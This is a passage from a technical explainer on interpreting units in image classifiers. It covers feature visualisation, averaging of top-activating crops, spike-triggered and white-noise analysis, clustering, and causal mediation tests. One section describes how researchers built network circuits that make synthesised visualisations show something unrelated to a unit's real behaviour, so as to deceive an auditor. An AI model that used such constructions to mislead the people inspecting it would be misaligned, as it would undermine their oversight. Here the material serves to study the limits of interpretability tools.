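Zhuang and colleagues tested whether the traced pictures contain what activates the unit by feeding them back into VGG-16. Pictures from deconvolution, guided backpropagation and LRP neither restored the chosen unit's activation nor kept the other units' activations low. The comparison favours their own method, which optimises for both of these results. A heatmap is also an unusual input, so the network might respond oddly to it even if the heatmap marks the right pixels.

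Anyone using guided backpropagation can test it on their own network by tracing several units of the same layer from the same position in the same photograph and comparing the heatmaps. A correlation of 0.9 between them would mean that they mostly show the photograph, while 0.2 would mean that they depend strongly on the choice of unit. The randomisation test should also be changed to start from the unit's own layer and move down, because the layers above don't affect the unit's heatmap.

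### Synthesising an image that activates the unit

Synthesis, also called activation maximisation, starts from random noise. A program calculates how each pixel affects the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats this many times. The result is usually noisy, so researchers add constraints, such as a penalty on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The constraints make the image easier to read, but they also produce some of what a viewer sees in it.

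A synthesised image might isolate the feature that causes a unit to respond. Crops from photographs may not show whether a unit responds to a dog's eye or its face, because the two nearly always appear together.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a synthesised image can have nothing to do with how a unit behaves on photographs. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, then trained a classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesised images. With a large constant k, their circuit amounts to

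B = max(D − kE, 0)

C = max(F − k(1 − E), 0)

A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. During synthesis, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its synthesised image shows a doughnut. Photographs are easy to tell from synthesised images because synthesis starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. The classifier that separates them was right on 99.49% of new images. When the researchers gave every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 such a circuit, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the units' synthesised images show the Mona Lisa.

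Their other construction doesn't need a classifier. Synthesised images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so they added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds any level seen in photographs. This made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical, without changing the network's accuracy.

These networks show how someone could deceive an auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. They synthesised an image for each class and correlated the activations it produced in each layer with those produced by photographs of the class. They then rescaled the correlations so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. For example, if photographs of the same class had a correlation of 0.5 and photographs of different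 classes had a correlation of 0.2, a synthesised cat that had a correlation of 0.23 with cat photographs would score (0.23 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.1.

Through the first two thirds of the layers, photographs of a class were about as similar to photographs of other classes as to the image synthesised for their own class. They became more similar to the synthesised image only in the last third. Some difference in colours and textures would be acceptable, but the gap extended to layers that other researchers describe as responding to object parts. The test covered only class units in the last layer and one method of synthesis, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for hidden units.

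#### What the highest and lowest points can establish

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what a unit's extreme images can reveal about its other activations. Suppose an observer knows the images that give a unit its lowest and highest activations, 0 and 10, and wants to predict its activation on other images. Always guessing 5 gives an error of at most 5, and no method based on the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For any such method and any unit, there is another unit with the same two images and the same extreme values for which the prediction is wrong by at least 5 on some image.

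This holds for neural networks in general, including those trained in the usual way to minimise error, and even for functions that only increase. It doesn't hold for a constant or for a linear function of a single input. Knowing that the activation changes only slowly between similar images can also help an observer judge whether it is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

The theorem rules out a guarantee. A single exception is enough to do that, however rare exceptions may be, so the theorem doesn't show that synthesised images are useless in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim, and always combining them with other evidence such as photographs. They add that other researchers have found ways to manipulate top-activating photographs too.

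### What people can predict from the pictures

Borowski and colleagues measured how useful the pictures are by asking people to predict a unit's response. Participants saw images that activated a channel of Inception-V1 very strongly and very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised reference images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images they were right close to 50% of the time, about what guessing would give. They also reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

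Ten people took part in this experiment, and 23 in a second one that varied the presentation. When participants saw a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthesised image. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy rose to 91% and 72% respectively. Someone presenting a unit should therefore include photographs that activate it weakly as well as ones that activate it strongly. Experts did no better than other participants, and channels chosen for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than random ones.

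Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by using new photographs from the two extremes of the unit's activation range. A participant could notice that all the reference images show dogs and pick the new photograph of a dog, without knowing which part of a dog the unit responds to.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this more difficult kind of prediction in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The researchers recruited 323 people online, and two of the researchers also took the test as experts.

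| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

All the reference images helped by about the same small amount. A simple rule that ignores the unit and always keeps the main object visible scored 63%. These results did not show the supposed advantage of synthesised images, which is that they isolate the cause of a response. Accuracy varied greatly between units and tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects. A fixed square is also crude, since it may cover several features at once.

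The two studies suggest that people learn which photographs activate a unit much better than they learn which part of a photograph is responsible. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the gap between 92% and 67% isn't a precise measure of this difference. But the gap is a reason not to treat a clear set of crops as proof of what causes the response.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that units didn't become easier to understand with a larger model or dataset, or with a different architecture or training method. The study didn't include the largest vision model of the time, whose weights were not public. It also tested only single units, so features spread over many units might have become clearer without affecting the result.

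### Building pictures from the statistics of real images

*VITAL* (2025) tries to make synthesised images more like photographs by matching the activations that photographs produce. To picture a hidden unit, it collects the 50 image patches that activate the unit most strongly, taking at most one per photograph. It then adjusts a random image until the distribution of activations in several layers resembles that of the patches. It uses LRP to give more weight to the activations that contributed to the unit's response.

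The program matches generated values to targets by rank. Suppose a channel has the values 3, 1 and 2 at three positions of the generated image, and the sorted values for the patches average 0, 4 and 8. The largest generated value gets the largest target and the smallest gets the smallest, so the targets are 8, 0 and 4. The mean squared error is (25 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 10, and the program changes the image to reduce it. This matching controls which values occur but not where, and *VITAL* reports that some generated objects have an unrealistic structure as a result.

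CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, gave the intended label to 66.6% of the images generated for class units in a ResNet-50, compared with 69.1% of real photographs and 12.9% of images from MACO, a recent competing method. The score is high partly because the method is designed to copy the statistics of real photographs of the class.

The results for hidden units are more relevant here but weaker. The evaluation covered 90 units and compared each unit's response to generated images with its response to the 50 photographs that activate it most. The generated image gave the higher activation in about 56% of comparisons, compared with 26% for MACO and 31% for an older method. The low figures for the older methods are surprising, because Geirhos and colleagues found that synthesised images usually activate units more strongly than photographs do. The difference may be due to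 the synthesis settings or to using only the strongest photographs for comparison.

Two user studies favoured *VITAL* over its competitors, but participants had little confidence in their interpretations of some hidden units. The method also can't reveal a feature missing from the patches it starts with. In the earlier example, the 50 strongest patches would all show snow, so the generated image would contain no sky.

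*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores a unit's example images instead of producing new ones. It uses another model to turn each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. From these lists, it calculates how clear the common theme is and whether the examples contain several distinct themes. The paper compares these scores with human judgements in user studies. The scores can quickly sort a layer of 512 units into those with a single theme and those that need closer inspection. But they depend on the choice of examples, so 100 crops of snow would score high for clarity even if the unit usually responds to sky.

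## Averaging the pictures: what it reveals and what it hides

In 1878 Francis Galton averaged portraits of several people by projecting them faintly, one after another, onto a single photographic plate to bring out what they had in common. In their 2014 paper *AverageExplorer*, Zhu, Lee and Efros trace the idea from Galton to the artist Jason Salavon, who averaged a hundred hand-picked photographs of children with Santa Claus. His result is blurred, but a Santa with a smaller figure on his knee is still visible. When Zhu and colleagues averaged the top hundred results of a Google search for "kids with Santa", they got an almost shapeless blur, because Santa's pose and distance from the camera varied too much.

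To average a unit's top-activating crops, one centres each crop on the strongest response, brings all the crops to the same size, and takes the mean at each pixel position, separately for red, green and blue:

A(u) = Σ w_i x_i(u) / Σ w_i

Here x_i(u) is the value of crop i at position u, and w_i is the crop's weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives the plain average. Where a crop extends past the edge of its photograph, it is best to leave the missing pixels out of both sums, since filling them with grey would pull the borders of the average towards grey.

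Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, weighted each crop by its activation divided by the unit's highest activation. They used at most 100 crops per unit and dropped any crop below 70% of the maximum. Weights between 0.7 and 1 have little effect on the average. The effective number of crops is (Σw)² / Σw², so if half the weights are 1 and half are 0.7, 100 crops count as 97. Their published formula divides by the maximum number of crops, 100, instead of the sum of the weights. Taken literally, this darkens the picture, so the average of 40 crops with a mean weight of 0.8 would have 32% of the proper brightness.

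### Why shared structure remains

Suppose each crop consists of a shared pattern s and some variation e_i of its own:

x_i(u) = s(u) + e_i(u)

The plain average is then s(u) plus the mean of the n variations. If these are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their mean has a standard deviation of σ/√n. On a grey scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), averaging 100 crops reduces a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.02. Another tenfold reduction would take 10,000 crops, and few units respond strongly to that many.

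Averaging removes less variation when the crops are related, as when several come from one photograph or one photo session. If the variations of any two crops have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation left after averaging n crops is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ρ = 0.1, averaging 100 crops reduces a standard deviation of 0.2 only to 0.066, and no number of crops brings it below 0.063.

Averaging multiplies a feature's contrast by the fraction of crops that contain it. A feature with a contrast of 0.3 that appears in a tenth of the crops has a contrast of 0.03 in the average, barely more than the leftover variation of 0.02. Software that stretches a faint average to the full range from black to white also magnifies this leftover variation, and viewers may then see shapes in it. Displaying all averages on the same fixed scale avoids the problem.

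### Blur, mixture and cancellation

If the pattern's position varies between crops, the average smears it over the spread of positions:

A(u) = Σ_d p(d) s(u − d)

where p(d) is the share of crops in which the pattern is displaced by d. For example, take a dark bar that is 4 pixels wide and has a contrast of 0.6. If it is equally likely to start at any of 12 neighbouring pixels, it becomes a smudge 15 pixels wide with a contrast of at most 0.2.

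Centring on the strongest response can't remove all of this spread, because activation maps are coarse. In the third convolutional layer of the scene classifier described at the start, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart. Even if the unit always responds most strongly at the nearest position, the feature can lie up to 8 pixels to either side of the crop's centre. When positions are spread evenly over a width D, stripes that repeat every T pixels keep a fraction

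sin(πD/T) / (πD/T)

of their contrast. With D = 16, a pattern that repeats every 64 pixels keeps 90%, and one that repeats every 8 pixels disappears. The outline of a tiger's body can therefore survive in an average that has lost the tiger's stripes. Differences in pose, size and viewpoint widen the spread further.

Rafegas and colleagues found that a unit's average image was blurred when its crops varied greatly. They speculated that such units might belong to a distributed code, in which many units represent an object together. But crops also vary when they show one kind of object in many poses, so a blurred average is weak evidence that a unit lacks a specific role.

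When a unit responds to two kinds of input, the average is a mixture that may resemble neither. If half the crops show dogs' faces and half show mazes, the average shows the two superimposed, each at half its contrast. Colours mix too, so equal numbers of pure red crops (1, 0, 0) and pure green ones (0, 1, 0) average to olive (0.5, 0.5, 0), which occurs in none of them. If 95 crops show dogs and 5 show mazes, the average looks like an ordinary dog and the mazes are not visible.

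Opposite contrasts cancel. Suppose 60 crops show a dark head (0.2) on a light ground (0.8), and 40 show a light head on a dark ground. The averages are

head: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44

ground: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

In the average, the contrast between the head and the background is 0.12, although it is 0.6 in every crop. With 50 crops of each kind, the head would vanish, even if all 100 heads had the same shape and position.

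### Why averages favour colour and position

Averages are best at showing colours and fixed positions. A shared colour covers a large area, so it stays visible when the crops are slightly misaligned, but shapes and textures are lost unless the crops line up. For instance, the average wedding portraits that R&D World mentions show brides in white, standing to the right of the groom.

Many of Oramas and colleagues' average images for city classes were patches of colour, which suggests that the outfit classifier relies on colour. But a unit that responds to a knitted texture would also produce a red patch if the knitted clothes were mostly red, so a reader can't tell from the average whether the unit responds to the texture or the colour.

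Colour matters to at least some classifiers. When Rafegas and colleagues converted ImageNet photographs to grey, the error rate of a network called VGG-M rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. Part of the increase may have occurred because grey photographs differ from the colour ones the network was trained on.

They also measured each unit's colour selectivity from its average image. About 40% of units in the first layer were colour-selective, compared with about 20% in deeper layers. Averaging may exaggerate this decline, because deeper units have larger and more varied crops and, as Rafegas and colleagues noted, crops with different colours average to grey. A deep unit that responds to any vivid colour would therefore count as indifferent to colour.

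### The spike-triggered average

Neuroscientists use the same operation to find out what a neuron in the visual system responds to. They show an animal random patterns, collect the patterns that preceded each spike (the electrical pulse a neuron emits), and average them. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, explain when this spike-triggered average gives the right answer. They describe the neuron with a filter **k** and a function φ:

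P(spike | **s**) = φ(**k** · **s**)

where **s** is the list of pixel values in the pattern. The neuron multiplies the pattern by its filter, adds up the products, and φ turns the total into a probability of a spike.

Any pattern can be split into a part along **k** and a part perpendicular to it. Each pattern has a partner with the same part along **k** and the opposite perpendicular part. If all patterns of the same overall strength are equally common, as in Gaussian white noise (where each pixel is drawn independently from the same bell curve), the two partners appear equally often. They are also equally likely to cause a spike, so the perpendicular parts cancel and the average is a multiple of **k**.

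The method fails if the neuron responds equally to a pattern and its negative, because the parts along **k** then cancel as well. For example, if two pixels are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and the filter is (1, −1), a cell that outputs max(s₁ − s₂, 0) responds only to (1, −1), so its average is the filter itself. If the cell instead outputs (s₁ − s₂)², it responds equally to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its average is (0, 0). A standard model of complex cells in the visual cortex squares its filters' outputs in this way. In a classifier, a unit that combines dark-to-light and light-to-dark edges from the layer below would behave similarly.

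The choice of patterns can also mislead. Suppose a cell is shown the same four patterns but fires whenever 2s₁ + s₂ is positive. It fires for (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose average is (1, 0), so the second pixel seems to play no part. Gaussian noise would give an average in the correct direction, (2, 1). As Samengo and Gollisch point out, more data doesn't remove this kind of bias.

Photographs raise a related problem because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. For Gaussian patterns with covariance matrix C, the average is proportional to C**k** instead of **k**. If two pixels have a correlation of 0.9 and the unit uses only the first, the average is proportional to (1, 0.9), so the second pixel looks almost as important as the first. Multiplying the average by the inverse of C restores (1, 0). This correction is exact only for distributions that are stretched versions of a rotationally symmetric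 one, and the distribution of real photographs is not.

Covariance analysis can recover filters that averaging cancels. It finds directions in which the patterns that caused spikes vary more or less than the full set. For the cell that outputs (s₁ − s₂)², these patterns have twice the usual variance along (1, −1) and none along (1, 1), which reveals the filter. In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, this kind of analysis found two preferred features in 17 of 26 complex cells in cats. The method also works on artificial units. *Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) applied it with 500,000 random frames to a network modelled on the cortex, and each of the four units it presents was excited by several features.

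### White noise on trained classifiers

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) studied single units in image classifiers by feeding in a million random patterns and averaging them according to each unit's response. They report that the averages matched the filters' learned weights, as the theory predicts for the first layer, where a unit applies one filter to the pixels. For the CIFAR-10 network, they had to replace ReLU with a different function because some units never responded to noise.

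They also averaged the noise images that a classifier assigned to each class. For a digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy, the averages from a million noise images were recognisable pictures of the digits 0 to 7. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are less well aligned than the digits, the averages did not resemble their classes.

Borji and Lin then used each set of averages as templates, giving a test image the label of the template that matched it best.

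| Templates | Digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% | 23.7% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression, a linear classifier | 47.6% | not given |
| Mean training image of each class | 63.1% | 28.7% |
| Chance | 10% | 10% |

The noise averages from logistic regression didn't look like digits, but they worked far better for classifying digits than the recognisable averages from the convolutional network. So how recognisable an average is to a person is a poor guide to how much information it contains.

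ImageNet was much harder. With a million patterns, the best network's averages classified 0.18% of images correctly, compared with 0.1% by chance. The network had assigned no patterns to 564 of the 1,000 classes. The patterns were 32 pixels wide, whereas the networks had been trained on images 224 pixels wide, so a larger experiment might do better.

The method worked well for a feature with a fixed position. Borji and Lin put a small mark in the same corner of half the zeros in a training set and relabelled those images as ones. The noise averages of the network trained on this set had a strong response at that corner. This is the easiest case for averaging, since the mark never moved or changed contrast.

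### Separating the unit from the dataset

The mean training images in the table classified 63.1% of digits correctly, though no network was used to make them. A clear average of a unit's crops might likewise reflect what the photographs have in common rather than what the unit selects.

Borji and Lin's other noise experiments illustrate the risk. When they built the noise from components of the training images, the averages looked more like the classes. About 100 patterns were enough with noise from a partly trained image generator, compared with around 10,000 with white noise. The network's labels still determined the differences between the averages, but part of the averages' resemblance to real images came from the noise.

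A baseline average separates the two influences. It is made from crops of random photographs of the same class, one for each of the unit's crops and cut at the same coordinates. Matching the coordinates matters because photographers tend to put the subject in the centre and the sky is usually at the top. Subtracting the baseline from the unit's average gives a difference image.

Suppose the centre of a unit's average has a grey value of 0.25, compared with 0.30 for a baseline from the same class and 0.50 for a baseline from all classes. The unit's average is then 0.25 darker than the all-class baseline. The choice of class explains 0.20 of that difference, and the unit's preference within the class explains the other 0.05.

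The same-class baseline can also hide a unit's role. If a unit responds equally to every Siamese cat, its crops come from a more or less random set of Siamese photographs, so subtracting the Siamese baseline leaves nothing. Both differences are therefore worth showing. Subtracting the all-class baseline shows how the unit's crops differ from images in general, and subtracting the same-class baseline shows how they differ from other images of the class.

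A difference image contains the leftover variation of both averages. With σ = 0.2 and 100 independent crops in each average, its standard deviation is 0.2 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.028. Using 10,000 crops for the baseline reduces this to 0.020. To check whether the whole picture differs from the baseline by more than chance, one can make 199 more averages of 100 random crops each and measure how far each lies from the baseline. The unit's average has a 1 in 200 probability of lying farther away than all 199 by chance.

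Zhu and colleagues used a similar safeguard when searching a photo collection for recurring patches. They compared each candidate with patches from random Flickr photographs and favoured those whose closest matches came mostly from the collection itself. This removed patches that look alike only because such patches are common everywhere.

### Averaging heatmaps

One can average heatmaps with the same formula, but their values can be positive or negative. If a pixel's effect on the unit is +0.6 in half the heatmaps and −0.6 in the other half, the average is 0, although the pixel affects the unit every time. Taking absolute values first gives 0.6, but random noise no longer cancels. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 leaves a background of about 0.16, however many heatmaps one averages. Averaging the positive and negative parts separately keeps the direction of the effect, though each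 average still has some background from noise.

Scaling also matters because gradient size can vary greatly between images. If 99 heatmaps peak at 1 and one peaks at 100, that one supplies about half of the average. Dividing each heatmap by its maximum prevents this, but lets a single extreme pixel set the scale. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values gives every heatmap the same total weight.

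Heatmaps also need more precise alignment than photographs because they often consist of lines a pixel or two wide. A 2-pixel line spread evenly over 16 positions keeps an eighth of its contrast. Smoothing each heatmap before averaging prevents the average from breaking up into faint speckles, but it doesn't restore the lost detail.

Without alignment, the average heatmap mostly reflects where photographers place their subjects. Aligning the heatmaps on the unit's response creates a different problem. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have more influence than those at its edge, so almost any unit in the layer will show a bright blob in the middle of its average. A good baseline is the average heatmap of other units in the same layer, made from their own top-activating crops.

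### Grouping the crops first

If a unit's crops fall into several kinds, averaging each kind separately avoids mixing them. In the example with 60 dark heads and 40 light ones, each group's average would have the full contrast of 0.6.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, grouped images by how the network represents them. For a class unit, they recorded the 4,096 activations of a late layer on each training image of the class, then reduced these to 50 numbers and finally to a position on a two-dimensional map. They divided the map into ten clusters and averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each. The bell pepper clusters separated red, green and yellow peppers, and the movie theatre clusters separated interiors from façades.

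For each hidden unit, the groups came from the 1,000 images or patches, out of 50,000, that activated it most. In the first two layers, a unit's groups did not differ noticeably. From the third layer upwards they did, at first in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers in the kind of object.

Nguyen and colleagues used averaged images as starting points for synthesised images, and averages of 15 worked better than single images or averages of 50, 100 or 200. This result may not hold for averages that people look at directly. Averaging 15 images reduces the variation only from 0.2 to 0.052, while averaging 100 reduces it to 0.02. Using fewer images probably helps because images close to a cluster's centre are more alike.

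They also had to choose the number of clusters by hand. The clustering method returns as many groups as requested, whether or not the unit has that many roles. Clustering random crops from the same classes shows how distinct the groups would look if the unit had played no part in selecting the crops.

The clusters also depend on how similarity is measured. When Zhu and colleagues clustered photographs of faces by colour and edges, the groups partly reflected the colour of the background. Clustering by activations can cause a similar problem, because activations reflect everything in the photograph, including things the unit ignores.

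*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) therefore clusters images by what caused the unit to respond. For each of a unit's 100 top-activating images, it calculates the contribution of every unit in the layer below as activation times gradient, as in shortlisting. Suppose the unit's activation is 2 × fur + 3 × lines, where fur and lines are the activations of two lower units. A dog with fur = 5 and lines = 0 has contributions of (10, 0), and a maze with fur = 0 and lines = 4 has contributions of (0, 12). A third lower unit responds to grass, but its weight is zero, so it contributes nothing. Clustering by contributions therefore puts dogs on grass and dogs indoors together, whereas clustering by activations might separate them.

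Dreyer and colleagues tested this on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to measure how similar the crops were. Clustering by contributions separated the crops better than clustering by activations, and almost as well as clustering the crops directly with another large vision model. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 units became much more uniform once split in two. One of these units responded to printed letters and to orcas, and another to badgers and to ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

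Splitting a unit in two was not enough when it had three features. CLIP is also an imperfect measure of similarity. One unit seemed to respond to triangular shapes, both in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP placed windmills and dogs far apart, although the unit may respond to the same feature in both. Dreyer and colleagues didn't test whether people found the split units clearer, and they displayed sets of crops instead of averages. Their result supports grouping by contributions, but the crops in each group still need aligning before an average will be sharp.

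### Aligning the crops by hand

*AverageExplorer* lets a user sharpen an average image by painting a colour, sketching a line or selecting a patch on it. The program searches every photograph for a match within 64 pixels of that place, gives better matches more weight, and warps each photograph so that the matching parts line up.

Zhu and colleagues measured the alignment by marking points such as the corners of the eyes on averages of faces and transferring the marks to the individual photographs. The table gives the mean error in pixels on faces 200 pixels wide.

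| Method | BioID | LFPW | Caltech Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average of all faces | 4.80 | 5.97 | 5.05 |
| Automatic clustering (k-means) | 3.90 | 5.75 | 4.74 |
| More advanced clustering with automatic alignment | 3.73 | 5.28 | 4.65 |
| *AverageExplorer* | 1.93 | 3.38 | 2.65 |

Clustering alone helped only a little on two of the three collections. The interactive method did much better, though it transferred only about 71% of the points on those two collections. Leaving out difficult faces may have lowered its error.

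The drawback for studying a unit is that the user decides what to sharpen, so a user who expects a snout may give the most weight to the few crops that contain one. But users can't produce any picture they like. When Zhu and colleagues asked five beginners for pictures of things with too few examples in the collections, such as two Santas or a sitting horse, the results were blurred or irrelevant, and the users nearly always realised that the task was impossible. Reporting the effective number of crops would expose a subtler bias, because an average of 100 crops that effectively depends on eight shows little of the other 92.

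### Showing the spread and the single crops

A variance image records how much the crops differ at each pixel:

V(u) = (1/n) Σ (x_i(u) − A(u))²

The variance image distinguishes an area that is grey in every crop from one where light and dark have averaged to grey. In the example with 60 dark heads and 40 light ones, the standard deviation is 0.29, whereas it would be 0 if every crop were the same grey. But the deviation is the same for the head and the ground, so the variance image is flat and doesn't show the head's shape.

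Covariance between pixels does reveal the contrast between head and ground, because whenever the head is darker than its average, the ground is lighter by the same amount. Principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which the crops vary most, would therefore return this contrast as a component. Real crops also vary in overall brightness, and that may well be the strongest component for any unit. One should therefore compare the components with those of random crops, as in the covariance analysis of neurons.

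The simplest safeguard is to show a sheet of individual crops beside the average. The crops should be a random sample of those in the average, since a hand-picked set can repeat the average's bias. If a fifth of the unit's crops show something different, a sheet of 16 has about a 3% chance of including none of them, and a sheet of 25 about 0.4%.

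## Testing whether the pictured feature drives the class decision

A classifier can rely on a unit to recognise ski resorts, and the unit's averaged visualisation can show snow, even though the unit affects the decision only through its weaker response to bright sky. To test whether snow affects the decision through the unit, an experimenter has to change the snow and control the unit's activation in the same experiment.

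### Editing the image while holding the unit

The test uses a photograph x of a ski resort and a copy x′ in which bare ground replaces the snow. As before, a(x) is the unit's activation on x, and f(x, v) is the network's output, here the "ski resort" score, when v replaces that activation.

1. Run the original photograph. The unit outputs 10 and the score f(x, a(x)) is 8.
2. Run the edited copy. The unit falls to 2 and the score f(x′, a(x′)) falls to 5.
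3. Run the edited copy again, but overwrite the unit's whole activation map with the one from the original. The score f(x′, a(x)) is 7.

Removing the snow lowers the score by 3 points. When the unit is held at its original value, removing the snow lowers the score by only 1 point, so 2 of the 3 points pass through the unit and 1 reaches the score by other routes. If the unit had stayed at 10 in the second run, the picture would have been misleading. If the unit had fallen to 2 but the third run had still given 5, the unit would respond to snow without passing the effect on to the score.

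This subtraction comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces an effect. If a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin, the drug affects their health directly and also through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this to language models, treating single neurons as the intermediate step, like the aspirin. In their example, a model gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% as the next word after "The nurse said that". Changing "nurse" to "man" changes these probabilities to 2.4% and 31.5%. They measured how much of such a change passes through particular neurons, and found that a small part of the network accounted for much of it.

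A network can process the same photograph under any combination of edits and units held fixed, so all three scores can come from one image, whereas a drug trial can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey, describes the effect that passes through a component as one of the most common measures of its importance. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) applies the same analysis to gender bias in GLIP, a model that combines images and text, by masking or replacing gender in the input.

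### What the calculation assumes

The 2 points come from putting the unit's original value into the edited copy. Putting its edited value into the original photograph can give a different answer. If that lowers the score from 8 to 6.5, the unit carries 1.5 points by this measure. *Causal Mediation Analysis with a Three-Dimensional Image Mediator* (2023) describes both ways of splitting a total effect. The two results agree if the unit adds its own separate term to the score, as channels do just before average pooling and a single linear layer. In earlier layers they can differ. Here, the 1 point that bypasses the unit and the 1.5 points it carries account for 2.5 of the 3-point total, and the remaining half point appears only when the snow and the unit change together.

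The two answers differ most when units are redundant. Suppose the output is max(a, b), and removing the snow lowers both units from 1 to 0. Holding a at 1 restores the whole output, so a appears to account for the entire effect, and so does b. But putting a's edited value into the original photograph changes nothing, so a appears to account for none of it. A large disagreement is a reason to hold the related units as a group. A finer analysis can also change one unit while the others keep their original values. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses this approach to separate the contributions of several concepts inside a network.

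The calculation attributes the whole change in the classifier's output to removing the snow, so the edit must change nothing else. Replacing snow with bare ground also darkens that area and may add evidence for another class, such as "quarry". Repeating the test with grass and with a blurred patch would show how much the result depends on the substitute.

Image generators can make more natural edits, but they aren't reliable. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) used one to remove the object named in a unit's description while keeping the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the matching unit's activation close to zero. In other cases the generator failed to remove the object or left artefacts, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the description or the edit was wrong.

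Holding the unit also creates a combination that probably never occurred in training, a strongly active snow unit in a scene without snow, so the objection about unfamiliar internal inputs applies here as it does to ablation. The shares of units in different layers also overlap. The same 2 points might pass through a unit in the third layer and then one in the fifth, and adding the two shares would count them twice.

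With many photographs, averaging the points is better than averaging the percentages. If a photograph's score falls by 0.1 in total, with a fall of 0.3 through the unit and a rise of 0.2 by other routes, the unit's share is 300%. A few such photographs would dominate an average of percentages but barely affect an average of points.

#### The random-region control

Damaging almost any large part of a photograph can lower the score, so the control is an edit of the same kind and size in a randomly chosen region without snow. Suppose this edit lowers the score from 8 to 7.4, or to 7.5 with the unit held fixed. Then 0.6 of the 3 points could come from the editing itself rather than the loss of snow, but only 0.1 of the 2 points that pass through the unit could.

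The position of the random regions matters as well as their size. If most of them fall on empty sky, almost any edit to the subject of the photograph will look important next to them. Regions on the ski lifts or the lodge would give a fairer comparison.

### Objects and their surroundings

Singla and Feizi created *Salient ImageNet* to find out whether classifiers recognise an object by its own features or by its usual surroundings. They called a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it only tends to appear with the object, like fingers in photographs of sticking plasters.

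They chose the five units per class that contributed most, on average, to the class score. The units came from a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input, because units in networks trained this way are often easier to interpret. An earlier method favoured units that help to predict a classifier's mistakes, so it would miss a unit that responds to water and reliably leads to the right answer on ducks.

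For each pair of unit and class, five paid workers judged whether the feature that activated the unit belonged to the main object, to a separate object or to the background. They saw a definition and three ordinary photographs of the class, along with the five images that most activated the unit among those the network assigned to the class. Each of these five images came with a heatmap and a version altered to activate the unit more strongly. The altered version sometimes clarified an ambiguous heatmap. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the unit responded to the wires.

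The majority judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and these were spread over 93 of the 232 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. Spurious features were more common among the fourth- and fifth-ranked units than among higher-ranked ones, so a limit of five per class probably misses some spurious features.

A judgement based on five images might not hold for others, so for each spurious feature, Singla and Feizi collected the 65 training images of the class that activated the unit most, about 5% of the total. They showed new workers the top five and the bottom five of these. In 152 of 160 cases (95%), the majority said that the heatmaps marked the same feature in both groups. This supports the labels within the strongest 5% of responses, but a unit could still respond to something else in the rest of the class.

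#### Adding noise to the marked region

To test whether a classifier uses the marked region, they added random noise to it:

x + σ (z ⊙ m)

Here z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, m is the heatmap scaled from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies matching pixels. With σ = 0.25, a pixel with a heatmap value of 1 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, while one with a value of 0.2 receives 0.05. They used noise instead of black patches because the classifiers had not trained on images with black regions, so black patches might lower accuracy just by being unfamiliar.

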